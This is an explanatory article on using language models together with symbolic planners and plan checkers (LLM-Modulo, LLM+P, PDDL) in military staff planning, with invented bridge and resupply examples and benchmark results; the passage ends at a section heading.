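# Pairing language models with deterministic planners and verifiers in military planning

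## How military plans are made and what software can check

Military planning turns an order from a higher headquarters into instructions that units can carry out. In battalions (several hundred soldiers) and larger units, a staff of officers does most of this work, with each officer handling one part of the problem, such as intelligence, movement or supply. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue that staffs exist because a commander's attention is limited. No single commander can keep track of changing intelligence, the state of every friendly unit, the terrain and the supply situation while also making a steady stream of decisions.

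Armed forces are giving language models a growing share of military planning. A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given documents and a request, it can draft in minutes what takes a staff hours, but predicting text doesn't guarantee that the trucks in a drafted plan would arrive on time. One remedy is to pair the model with deterministic software, which always returns the same output for the same input, and use that software for the parts of the plan it can compute or check. Those parts depend on how a staff builds a plan.

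### From mission to order

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) explains the US Army's seven-step planning procedure to junior leaders. *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process* maps NATO's tactical procedure, which has nearly the same seven steps.

In an invented example, a battalion of 600 soldiers receives an order at noon to seize a bridge 60 km away by 06:00 the next morning and hold it while a brigade of several thousand soldiers crosses. The battalion has 15 trucks that carry 20 soldiers each. The only road to the bridge has nowhere to pull off.

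| Step | In the bridge mission | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Eighteen hours remain; the staff gathers maps and orders | Mission analysis |
| Mission analysis | Tasks: take the bridge by 06:00 and keep it standing. Constraint: an artillery column has the road from midnight to 03:00. Assumption: one enemy platoon guards the bridge | Every later step |
| Course-of-action development | Course A: everyone by truck, in two trips. Course B: half by truck, half by helicopter | War game |
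| Course-of-action analysis (the war game) | The intelligence officer plays the enemy against A and B; the staff corrects timings and records who does what, when | Comparison, written order |
| Comparison | The staff weighs A against B on simplicity, speed and risk | Commander |
| Approval | The commander picks one | Written order |
| Orders production | Routes, timings and a task for each company | The companies' own planning |

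A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission, specifying who does what, where, when and with what. Under the Army handbook, the staff screens each one before going further. It must be feasible (it fits the available time, space and resources), acceptable (the gain justifies the cost and risk) and suitable (it does what the commander intends). It must also be complete, and it must differ substantially from the alternatives because staffs tend to develop one good option and several that aren't serious.

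Mission analysis is important because every later product uses the tasks, constraints and assumptions it identifies, as well as its criteria for comparing courses of action. The staff fixes those criteria before any course of action exists so that nobody can tailor them to a favourite. The documents state some of the output directly, such as the artillery column's claim on the road, but the staff has to infer the rest. For example, the order may not say to keep the bridge intact, but the brigade can't cross if it is destroyed.

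### Questions with a computable answer

Whether a unit can reach a place by a given time depends on distance, vehicle speed, terrain and fuel. Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, use this as their example of a question that can be answered with certainty from a structured model of the facts.

In course A, the trucks travel at 30 km/h and need two hours each way. Fifteen trucks carry 300 soldiers, half the battalion, so they must go out, come back and go out again, which takes six hours, ignoring loading. If they leave at 22:00, the second half arrives at 04:00, two hours early. Together the trucks cover 2,700 km and use 1,080 litres of fuel at 40 litres per 100 km.

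The artillery column delays the trucks. Their first trip reaches the bridge at midnight, just as the road closes, so they wait there until 03:00, get home at 05:00 and deliver the second half of the battalion at 07:00, an hour late. The latest departure that works is 20:00. The trucks are then home by midnight, wait for the column to pass, and deliver the rest of the battalion by 05:00.

All of that is arithmetic, which a program will do faster and more reliably than a tired captain. A program can also calculate that the 20:00 departure leaves 300 soldiers alone at the bridge for seven hours, up from four in the original timetable. But whether seven hours is an acceptable risk depends on what the enemy would do on finding them there, and on how much the higher commander cares about this bridge compared with the battalion. For course B, a program can check whether the helicopters have the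 range, but the staff has to guess whether their noise will prompt the defenders to blow up the bridge.

The two kinds of question are harder to separate than they look, because even calculations need inputs that somebody has to supply. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined software to support ammunition resupply for Army artillery units, which is among the most computable problems in war. The main obstacle, harder than writing the software, was getting the data, much of which exists only at individual units.

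### The unverified error chain

Suppose a staff overlooks the artillery column. It rates course A feasible, builds the 22:00 timetable, war-games it, and perhaps prefers A to B because A is simpler. Course B needs only one truck trip and would have avoided the closure. The commander therefore chooses the worse option because the staff missed one line, even though it did every later step carefully. *Military Decisionmaking Process* states that "errors committed early in the process become increasingly problematic as planning continues."

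An unverified error chain is a run of dependent planning steps in which each uses the last one's output and nothing independent checks it. Its simplest arithmetic goes as follows. If a plan takes n steps, and each comes out right with probability p, then the whole plan is right with probability

pⁿ

If a drafter gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, about 40% of ten-step plans will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

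The formula assumes independence, meaning that the chance of an error at one step is the same whatever happened at the others. Real planning breaks that assumption, and actual reliability can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. One misread annex can cause errors in five steps at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer plans and leaves more than 60% of plans error-free. But a step that a drafter handles well in isolation may go worse at the end of a long, muddled document. The formula also treats every error as fatal and ignores repairs, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly reliability falls. A later section refines it.

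Human staffs have ways to stop an error in one step from carrying into the next. While the staff does its mission analysis, the commander does a separate one, partly to judge the staff's work against it. Staffs hold briefings after mission analysis and after course-of-action development, and they use the war game to find plans that would fail. These checks take time, and units skip steps when time is short. Trainers at the Army's combat training centres report that staffs often do much of their mission analysis during course-of-action development, when they should already be relying on it.

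Language models can add steps to the chain and reduce the number of checks. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which two students built a set of AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and raced a conventional staff of 14. One agent read all the scenario documents and listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks, while another handled intelligence. A third used their outputs to write the problem statement, mission statement and timeline. A fourth turned everything into a briefing without access to the original documents.

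The agents finished in two hours, including an hour of setup, compared with about five for the human staff, and the experimenters thought the agents' mission statements were clearer than the students'. But the agents' briefing lacked elements such as risk assessments, which the experimenters attributed to gaps in the agents' instructions. The fourth agent in the sequence never sees the source material, so it cannot restore what earlier agents left out. People noticed the omissions by comparing the briefing with human work, which a staff that had only the agents' briefing could not have done.

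In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), language models failed most often by leaving things out. The study gave twenty models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis. A separate model graded the results against 1,257 pass/fail requirements that planning experts had written. The best model met 62% of them. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for points that a single document states outright and 33% for points that the planner must infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. Planners wrote no briefs for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human staff would score, and 62% may be better than it sounds. The pattern of failures is a more useful finding than the score, because a missing constraint leaves no wrong sentence for a reviewer to catch.

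The models often made one kind of positive error. When the requirements listed a specific mistake to avoid in stating the known facts, such as treating an unconfirmed report as confirmed, the models made that mistake 44% of the time. Planning software that used such a "fact" would treat it as true.

### Planners, solvers and checkers

Three sorts of conventional software can take over parts of a plan.

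A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Its user describes the start, the goal and the available actions in a formal language, usually PDDL, and specifies the conditions each action needs and the changes it causes. In the bridge example, the start is 600 soldiers and 15 trucks at base, and the goal is 600 soldiers at the bridge by 06:00. The action "drive" needs an open road and moves a truck and its passengers to the other end in two hours.

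A solver finds values that satisfy a set of mathematical constraints, sometimes the best such values. Given the travel times, the road closure and the deadline, a solver can calculate that the latest possible departure is 20:00.

A checker accepts or rejects a finished plan, written by a person or a language model, but does not create plans. It could be a ten-line script that adds up travel times, a long list of rules, or a simulator that plays the plan out.

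Two properties from logic describe how far to trust these programs. A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks its specification, meaning the written rules, facts and goal it checks against. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every plan is sound. A planning method is complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Completeness is most useful when the search finds no plan, because the staff then knows that the mission is impossible as described and can ask higher headquarters for more trucks or time. When a language model fails to produce a valid plan, the staff learns much less, because one may still exist.

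Language models can work from the same formal descriptions. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) gives them the input files for Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, then measures how faithfully their plans translate into actions that a machine can execute. Fast Downward doesn't need that test because its search adds only actions whose conditions hold.

A sound checker guarantees only that a plan satisfies its specification. If the specification omits the artillery column, the checker correctly accepts the 22:00 timetable, but half the battalion still arrives late. This is a specification error, meaning that the specification is well formed but doesn't match the situation on the ground. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin give a simple example: if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then penguins can fly. The logic is valid, but the first premise is false. They also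 recall why the rule-based "expert systems" of earlier decades fell out of favour. The systems' answers were certain only within their designers' picture of the world, and a full picture takes a lot of work to write and is hard to keep current in a war.

The facts that a checker needs come from mission analysis, the step where the models in *MA-Bench* left so much out. One way to handle this is to keep people involved in that step. In another Modern War Institute article, a staff had an AI tool extract a draft mission analysis from the documents as a starting point, and officers still validated the essential tasks, judged the assumptions and assessed the risks themselves.

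### A battalion planner without a checker

In 2024 the US government asked small businesses for software to automate course-of-action development for battalions, which have small staffs and few automated tools. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, investigated whether a commercial product could do this, using AIP, Palantir's platform for building applications on top of language models. They defined what a battalion would need from such a tool, fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on operational manuals and other military documents, and tested it on tactical scenarios that senior military professionals had drafted. Their work did not include a program that recomputes a plan's distances and timings before a human sees it.

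Schroder and colleagues found that the tool showed promise in producing effective plans for some scenarios, but that it misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and was hard to integrate with other systems. The most notable gap was its poor handling of graphics. This is a serious problem because a course of action consists of a written statement and a sketch, and the sketch shows the boundaries between units, the routes and the positions. Without the sketch, the plan is incomplete and harder to check for conflicts such as two units using the same road.

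A checker would have helped with some of these failures more than others. Inconsistency does the least harm when a model is paired with a checker. If the model gives five different plans for the same request, a sound checker discards the ones that break the rules, and variety among the rest may be welcome. Misread data is worse. If the model misreads the number of trucks and the checker takes that number from the model, the checker will approve a plan that can't happen. The checker has to get such facts from another source, such as the unit's vehicle records. No checker can supply a sketch, though one that works on map coordinates would require the model to state its routes and positions precisely enough to test.

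Language models seem to be weak at spatial reasoning more generally. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions, and all categories of model did worse in complex terrain. When one side was far stronger than the other, models began to propose premature withdrawals or aggressive manoeuvres that were "mathematically unviable". Software that compares distances, times and force ratios should catch many of these unviable manoeuvres.

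Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division made a similar distinction when it took language models to a large training exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. The brigade used them for mission analysis and writing orders, and could send out a first warning order in under half an hour. It did not use them to develop courses of action because, Bell told reporters, the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). This is one commander's judgement after one exercise, and no measured comparison supports it. Bell did see a use for AI in testing courses of action before meeting the enemy, which is closer to checking plans than drafting them.

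## A model drafts and outside critics check: the LLM-Modulo framework

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) at Arizona State University propose a general way to add a checker to a tool like Schroder and colleagues' battalion planner. They argue that language models can't plan by themselves but are good at proposing plausible plans, which other software should test. They call the design LLM-Modulo, after a technique in automated logic in which a general search program passes specialised questions to specialised solvers.

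### The loop, step by step

1. A prompt generator combines the user's problem with the relevant facts and with instructions on the output format.
2. The language model writes a candidate plan.
3. A reformatter, which can be another language model, converts the plan into the form each critic reads, such as a timeline or a list of actions.
4. A bank of critics tests the plan, each looking for one kind of fault.
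5. A controller merges the critics' complaints into a new prompt, and the model revises its plan.
6. The loop stops when the critics accept the plan or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A critic's feedback can be a simple "no, try again", or it can list every fault and suggest a repair. The controller can also prompt the model for a different kind of plan from those that failed, which makes a good plan more likely.

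People stay out of the loop of drafting and checking. Experts help write the critics' rules once for each type of problem, and the user clarifies the request once for each new problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop because reviewing every draft would take too much of their time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan comes out right may be doing the planning without noticing.

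Published tests of the framework use puzzles, travel and meetings, but the bridge mission fits it easily. A movement-time critic would work out arrival times from distance, speed and truck capacity and compare them with the 06:00 deadline. A road-use critic would compare each convoy's hours on the road with other units' bookings. A fuel critic would multiply distance by consumption and compare the result with the stock, say 1,200 litres. The loop might run like this:

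| Round | The model's plan | Movement time | Road use | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave at 22:00; two trips with soldiers | Accepts: all there by 04:00 | Rejects: trucks drive home from midnight, when the artillery column has the road | Accepts: 1,080 litres |
| 2 | Leave at 16:00; one trip with spare ammunition and a guard, then two with soldiers, pausing from midnight to 03:00 | Accepts: all there by 05:00 | Accepts | Rejects: 1,800 litres |
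| 3 | Leave at 20:00; two trips with soldiers, with the same pause | Accepts: all there by 05:00 | Accepts | Accepts: 1,080 litres |

The third plan passes because the model has dropped the spare ammunition, and none of the three critics checks whether the soldiers at the bridge have enough to fight with. A staff could add an ammunition critic, but a model that revises until every critic passes the plan may still drop something else important that no critic checks.

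### Hard critics, soft critics and missing critics

The three critics in the example are hard critics, which test correctness. They check whether each action is possible when it happens, whether the timings work and whether the resources suffice. For plans in PDDL, the usual hard critic is VAL, a program that steps through the actions in order and checks that each one's conditions hold and that the final state meets the goal.

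Soft critics judge style, clarity or fit with someone's preferences. One might rate how easily a company commander could follow the order, or how well the order suits a battalion commander who likes simple plans. Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to act as a soft critic because the framework does not guarantee anything about style.

The correctness guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics. The loop releases a plan only after they accept it, so a released plan satisfies everything they test, however poor the model is. If a critic has a bug, or if the road-use critic's data omits the artillery column, the guarantee fails for whatever that critic checks.

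Completeness depends on the model. Critics can reject plans but can't create them unless they are built on planners, so if the model never proposes a valid plan, the loop runs out of rounds and returns nothing. As with a model working alone, that failure doesn't show that the mission is impossible.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics to the specialists in NASA mission planning, who can at best certify that they have "no objection" to a plan from their own point of view. A military staff works somewhat like this. The transport officer clears the road movement and the logistics officer clears the fuel, but neither vouches for the whole plan.

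Critics can only partly apply the Army's five screening tests for a course of action. Feasibility is mostly arithmetic, so critics can check much of it. A format critic can partly test completeness by checking that every company has a task, a route and a time. No critic can decide whether a risk is acceptable, such as leaving 300 soldiers alone at the bridge for seven hours. Suitability depends on interpreting the higher commander's intent. For distinguishability, a program can list the differences between two courses of action, but an officer has to judge whether they amount to a real choice. Critics also can't establish whether only one platoon is guarding the bridge.

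### Letting the model check itself

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that language models are better at checking plans than at writing them, although having a model check its own plan would be much simpler than using outside critics. For many problems, such as sudoku, checking an answer is easier than finding one. In their view, however, a model answers by approximately recalling its training text, so the logical difficulty of a task has little to do with how well the model performs it. They would expect a model to be good at spotting errors only if its training included many corrections of such errors.

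*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them and trying again. The problems were an arithmetic game, planning puzzles, and colouring the points of a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour. In almost all of the tests, self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and replaced them. The results improved substantially when a sound outside program did the checking. Most of that gain remained even when the program gave no explanation and the system just repeated the original question until an answer passed, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from knowing reliably when to stop.

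Researchers at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-checking. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, go through its plan one action at a time, look up each action's conditions, check whether they were met and write out the resulting situation. On puzzles with three to five blocks, this raised the share solved from 49.8% to 89.3%, compared with 91.5% when VAL did the checking. On puzzles with three to seven blocks, self-checking brought the model to about 80%, but only to 57.5% when the prompt no longer told it to work through each action.

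So Kambhampati and colleagues were too pessimistic about self-checking, at least for small puzzles whose rules are fully written down. But the gap between self-checking and VAL widens on larger puzzles. With three to seven blocks, self-checking reached 79.5% and VAL 92.7%. The most frequent error in self-checking was accepting a bad plan, which matters more to a staff than the percentages do. If VAL does the checking, an unsolved puzzle ends with a rejected plan and the user knows that it failed, whereas a model checking itself sometimes marks a wrong plan correct.

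### What the loop solved

The first retry experiments came before the framework had been fully described. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on two standard puzzles, Blocksworld (restacking blocks into a given order) and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane). They also used Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocksworld puzzles, 14% of the Logistics puzzles and 4% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles. People did better, with 39 of 50 volunteers solving a Blocksworld puzzle.

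The researchers then took 50 puzzles of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and sent VAL's error reports back to it for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld puzzles, 35 of the Logistics puzzles and 5 of the disguised ones. The Blocksworld and Logistics puzzles took between three and four rounds on average.

*Position* summarises the experiment as an improvement to 82% and 70%, without mentioning that GPT-4 had already failed all of these puzzles. If the 50 were typical of all the failures, the first attempt and the retries together would solve about 88% of Blocksworld, 74% of Logistics and 14% of the disguised puzzles. The disguised puzzles are logically identical to the Blocksworld ones, so the validator checks them equally well, and the score is low because GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan.

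Travel planning is closer to staff work, because a plan has to meet many unrelated requirements at once. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested models on 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, such as three days in Myrtle Beach, starting from Washington, on $1,400. GPT-4-Turbo alone met 85% of the individual common-sense requirements and 52% of the travellers' own constraints, but only 4.4% of its plans met all of them. With critics checking its plans for up to ten rounds, that share rose to 20.6%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's share rose from zero to 5%. People can solve all of these requests.

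The critics worked better together than separately. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 5% with all of them, but 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, 1.6% with only the traveller's constraints and 1.1% with only the format check. The critics for cost, accommodation and the validity of the itinerary's details flagged errors most often, so these errors accounted for much of the rework.

Nearly 80% of the requests defeated the better model even after ten rounds. A simple formula shows that this is worse than bad luck. If a model has the same chance q of writing a valid plan in every round, and rounds are independent, then the chance of at least one valid plan in k rounds is

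1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.044 and k = 10, this comes to about 36%, well above the 20.6% that the loop achieved, even though the loop also gave the model feedback. The most likely explanation is that q varies a lot between requests. The model can satisfy some in a few tries but would fail others even after a hundred. When a critic is unsound, each retry is also another chance for a bad plan to be accepted.

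In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later repeated the TravelPlanner test with newer models and added 1,600 multi-city trips, 1,000 problems of meeting friends around a city and 1,000 of finding a free slot in several calendars. Each table cell shows the share of problems solved by the model alone and then with critics over ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unsolved by the best model with critics |
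|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Multi-city trips | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Meeting friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Calendar slots | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% | 11.2% |

Critics helped every model on every task, but much less when the problems were hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 of the 200 ten-city trips without critics and 15 with them.

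The critics in these tests had an advantage that a military staff would not have. They were the benchmarks' own grading code, adapted to give feedback, so they checked plans against the same rules later used to score them. A staff has no such code for its mission. Even so, one critic left out part of its task. The meeting task asks for as many meetings as possible, but its critic tests only whether the proposed meetings can happen, so it would pass a schedule with one meeting when five were possible.

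Some changes to the loop raised scores substantially. When GPT-4o-mini wrote several candidates in each round instead of one, its score on calendar slots rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. GPT-4o's score on the travel requests rose from 21.1% to 36.1% when the next prompt left out any hotel that a critic had rejected. For the bridge mission, the equivalent would be to stop offering the model departure times that clash with the artillery column.

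Detailed feedback also helped. On calendar scheduling, telling the model only that its answer was wrong was consistently less effective than explaining why, although reporting just the first error was about as effective as listing them all. This is in tension with Stechly and colleagues' finding that feedback hardly mattered, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

Gundawar and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo could write working critics from a description of what each should test, with only minor corrections. A staff could probably produce a fuel critic this way in minutes, but would have to test the code carefully, because an error in a hard critic removes the loop's guarantee.

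### When models solve the puzzles unaided

Newer results have weakened the claim that language models can't plan. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, was released within months of *Position*. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, found that the model solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. It solved only 23.6% of 110 longer puzzles that needed at least 20 steps.

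Newer models do much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL files but no tools. In the paper's revised version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best symbolic planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 solved only 152.

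These results weaken the argument that models need the framework because they are too weak to do without it, but they don't remove the need for critics. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and counted only those that passed, because language models are neither sound nor complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a validator, a user couldn't reliably tell those failures from the valid plans. The symbolic planners failed on many tasks too, but a sound planner that fails returns no plan, which is much safer than returning a wrong one.

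The same difficulty arises with impossible missions. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld puzzles with no solution. It recognised 27 as unsolvable, and for 54 it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. Newer models may well do better, but a model's answer still doesn't prove that no plan exists.

Conventional software also needs less computing power where it applies. The symbolic planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test used a single processor core and typically took seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner is far more efficient than their loop for problems it can solve. The loop makes most sense for problems that nobody can fully write down for a planner, which are common in military planning.

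Benchmark results for the newest models also depend heavily on how the researchers pose the problem. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), since updated with plans generated between June and September 2026, tested several models on Satellite, a domain about scheduling satellite observations. GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced valid plans 39% of the time. These figures average over four prompt styles, only one of which gave the problem in PDDL, as Corrêa and colleagues did. Across all eight models in the comparison, including small open ones, 57% of plans were valid with PDDL prompts, against 3% with an English description and no worked example. Across the whole study, the researchers also excluded about a third of the expected plans because they were missing or unreadable. Staffs write their orders in English, so the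 weaker results may be closer to their situation unless someone first translates the problem into PDDL.

GPT 6 Sol's errors on Satellite show why a critic should check the goal as well as the rules. About 97% of its plans broke no rule, but only 39% reached the goal, so a critic that looked only for illegal actions would have passed most of the failures. The same failure in the bridge example would be a timetable in which every truck movement is possible, the road is clear and there is enough fuel, but half the battalion is still at base at 06:00.

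*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that benchmark results show that models can plan, but points out that the number of solved tasks often obscures how good the plans are. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however long, and left planning with time and numerical quantities as an open challenge. The bridge mission is that sort of problem because it depends on departure times, a road closure and litres of fuel.

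## Translating a mission for a symbolic planner: LLM+P and its successors

In the LLM-Modulo loop, the language model still has to come up with the plan, and the critics can only reject what it proposes. An earlier design gives the model the smaller job of translating. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had GPT-4 turn an English request into PDDL, the notation that symbolic planners read, and left the planning to Fast Downward. The design has four steps:

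1. An expert writes a domain file, which lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects. The same file serves every problem of that type.
2. The language model reads a description of one problem, plus one worked example of a description and its translation. It then writes a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.
3. The planner reads both files and searches for a plan.
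4. The model puts the plan back into English.

Liu and colleagues reasoned that PDDL is just another language, and that language models are good at translation.

In LLM+P, the language model writes the problem file, which is part of the specification, and a symbolic planner produces the plan. When a model instead drafts a plan for a verifier to check, experts write that file. If the planner is sound and complete, finding a plan no longer depends on the model proposing a good one. However, the model now writes some of the facts that determine whether a plan counts as valid. Checking the plan with VAL would add very little, because VAL would use the same problem file.

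### A resupply mission in PDDL

In an invented mission, a forward unit needs one load of ammunition and one load of fuel from a depot. The depot has a light truck that weighs 11 tonnes loaded and a heavy truck that weighs 18 tonnes empty. Each truck carries one load at a time. The only road crosses a bridge with a 12-tonne limit.

The domain file defines three actions: load, unload and drive. This is the definition of drive:

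```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from)
                     (road ?from ?to)
                     (bears ?from ?to ?t))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to)
               (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks, which the planner fills with particular trucks and places. A truck can drive if it is at the starting place and a road that can bear its weight connects the two places. Afterwards the truck is at the new place and no longer at the old one. Loading works the same way. In *NL2Plan* (2024), where a language model also drafts the domain file, the model's "load" action requires the package and the vehicle to be in the same location, then moves the package from the location into the vehicle. The resupply version also requires the truck to be empty.

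The problem file describes this particular mission:

```
(:objects light heavy - truck
          depot forward - place
          ammo fuel - cargo)
(:init (at light depot)     (at heavy depot)
       (at ammo depot)      (at fuel depot)
       (empty light)        (empty heavy)
       (road depot forward) (road forward depot)
       (bears depot forward light)
       (bears forward depot light))
(:goal (and (at ammo forward) (at fuel forward)))
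```

No line in the file allows the heavy truck onto the road, and planners treat any fact missing from the starting situation as false, so the truck can't leave the depot. Whoever writes the file has to compare the trucks' weights with the bridge limit first. With extended versions of PDDL, the planner can make that comparison, although staffs often handle tonnages and schedules with the optimisation models covered in a later section.

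Asked for the shortest plan, the planner returns seven actions:

```
(load ammo light depot)
(drive light depot forward)
(unload ammo light forward)
(drive light forward depot)
(load fuel light depot)
(drive light depot forward)
(unload fuel light forward)
```

Even small problems need many facts. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces a file from the standard Logistics puzzle that uses more than 40 facts to describe moving three packages between four cities.

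Now suppose that the author of the domain file forgot about weight and left the `bears` condition out of the drive action. The planner returns a shorter plan:

```
(load ammo light depot)
(load fuel heavy depot)
(drive light depot forward)
(drive heavy depot forward)
(unload ammo light forward)
(unload fuel heavy forward)
```

The plan is valid and would pass VAL, but it sends an 18-tonne truck over a bridge rated for 12 tonnes. Either the driver stops and the fuel doesn't arrive, or the driver carries on and the unit may lose both the truck and the bridge.

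If the language model leaves a condition out of its translation, a better planner won't help, and searching for the shortest plan can make things worse. Removing a condition either makes the shortest plan shorter or leaves its length unchanged. If the plan gets shorter, it must violate the missing condition, because otherwise the planner would have found it before. So when following the omitted rule would make the shortest plan longer, an optimal planner will return a plan that violates it.

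### Three kinds of translation error

A model's translation can go wrong in three ways:

| Error | In the resupply mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The file doesn't parse | A bracket is missing, or the model invents a condition, such as `strong-enough`, that the domain file doesn't define | The planner stops with an error message |
| No plan exists | The model omits the line that lets the light truck cross towards the forward unit | The planner reports that it found no plan |
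| The file solves the wrong problem | The goal lists the ammunition but not the fuel, or a line lets the heavy truck cross | The planner returns a plan, with no warning |

GPT-4 made two of these errors in one file that Liu and colleagues print. Without a worked example, it invented a condition called `empty` and left out the fact that one block was on the table. When given the example, it wrote a correct file for the same problem.

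The way a domain file phrases a rule affects which mistakes get noticed. The resupply file uses permissions, so a truck may cross only if a line allows it. If the model forgets the light truck's line, the planner finds no plan and somebody investigates. The file could instead have used bans, with a line such as `(too-heavy heavy depot forward)` and a drive action that excludes any truck on the list. A forgotten line would then let the heavy truck cross without any warning. Permissions look safer, since omissions were the most common failure when language models analysed missions in *MA-Bench*. But a model that has overlooked the weight limit may well write a permission for both trucks.

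Goals have even less protection, because if the model leaves the fuel out of the goal, the problem only becomes easier to solve. The logistics agent in *Foundation Models for Logistics* (2025), described in the next section, therefore checks its translation of the goal before calling a planner.

When a language model has written the problem description, a planner's "no plan" result is hard to interpret. The mission may be impossible, or the model may just have left out a road.

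### What LLM+P achieved in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on seven types of puzzle from planning competitions, with 20 tasks of each type. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4 solved with a valid plan when it planned by itself with one example plan in the prompt, and how many were solved when it translated each task for the planner.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 plans | GPT-4 translates (LLM+P) |
|---|---|---|
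| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |

Without the worked translation, LLM+P solved none of the problems. When the translation was included, most failures came from problem files that lacked a starting fact. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, so the robot couldn't reach them. These failures were mostly easy to notice because the planner found no plan.

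The planner also found better plans than GPT-4. The researchers asked a home robot to put a bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. Under GPT-4's plan, the robot delivered the bottle and then went back for the can, for a travel cost of 31. The planner's route passed the can and the bin on the way to the pantry, which reduced the travel cost to 22.

These results are mostly out of date. Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2026 solve PDDL puzzles about as well as symbolic planners do, so translation is no longer needed to make up for a model that can't plan. It can still make checking easier, because a problem file is often much shorter than the plan a planner produces from it. An officer who knows the bridge can check the ten or so facts in the resupply file in a minute.

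Translation also lets a small model solve planning problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write problem files for Fast Downward. Together, the model and planner solved 78% of 100 Logistics problems. DeepSeek-R1, the best of six larger models that planned unaided, solved 56.8%. The comparison is uneven because the small model had both a planner and extra training on the benchmark's problems. But a model of that size can run on a single graphics card, which would matter to a battalion with a poor network connection.

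### How often models write the right file

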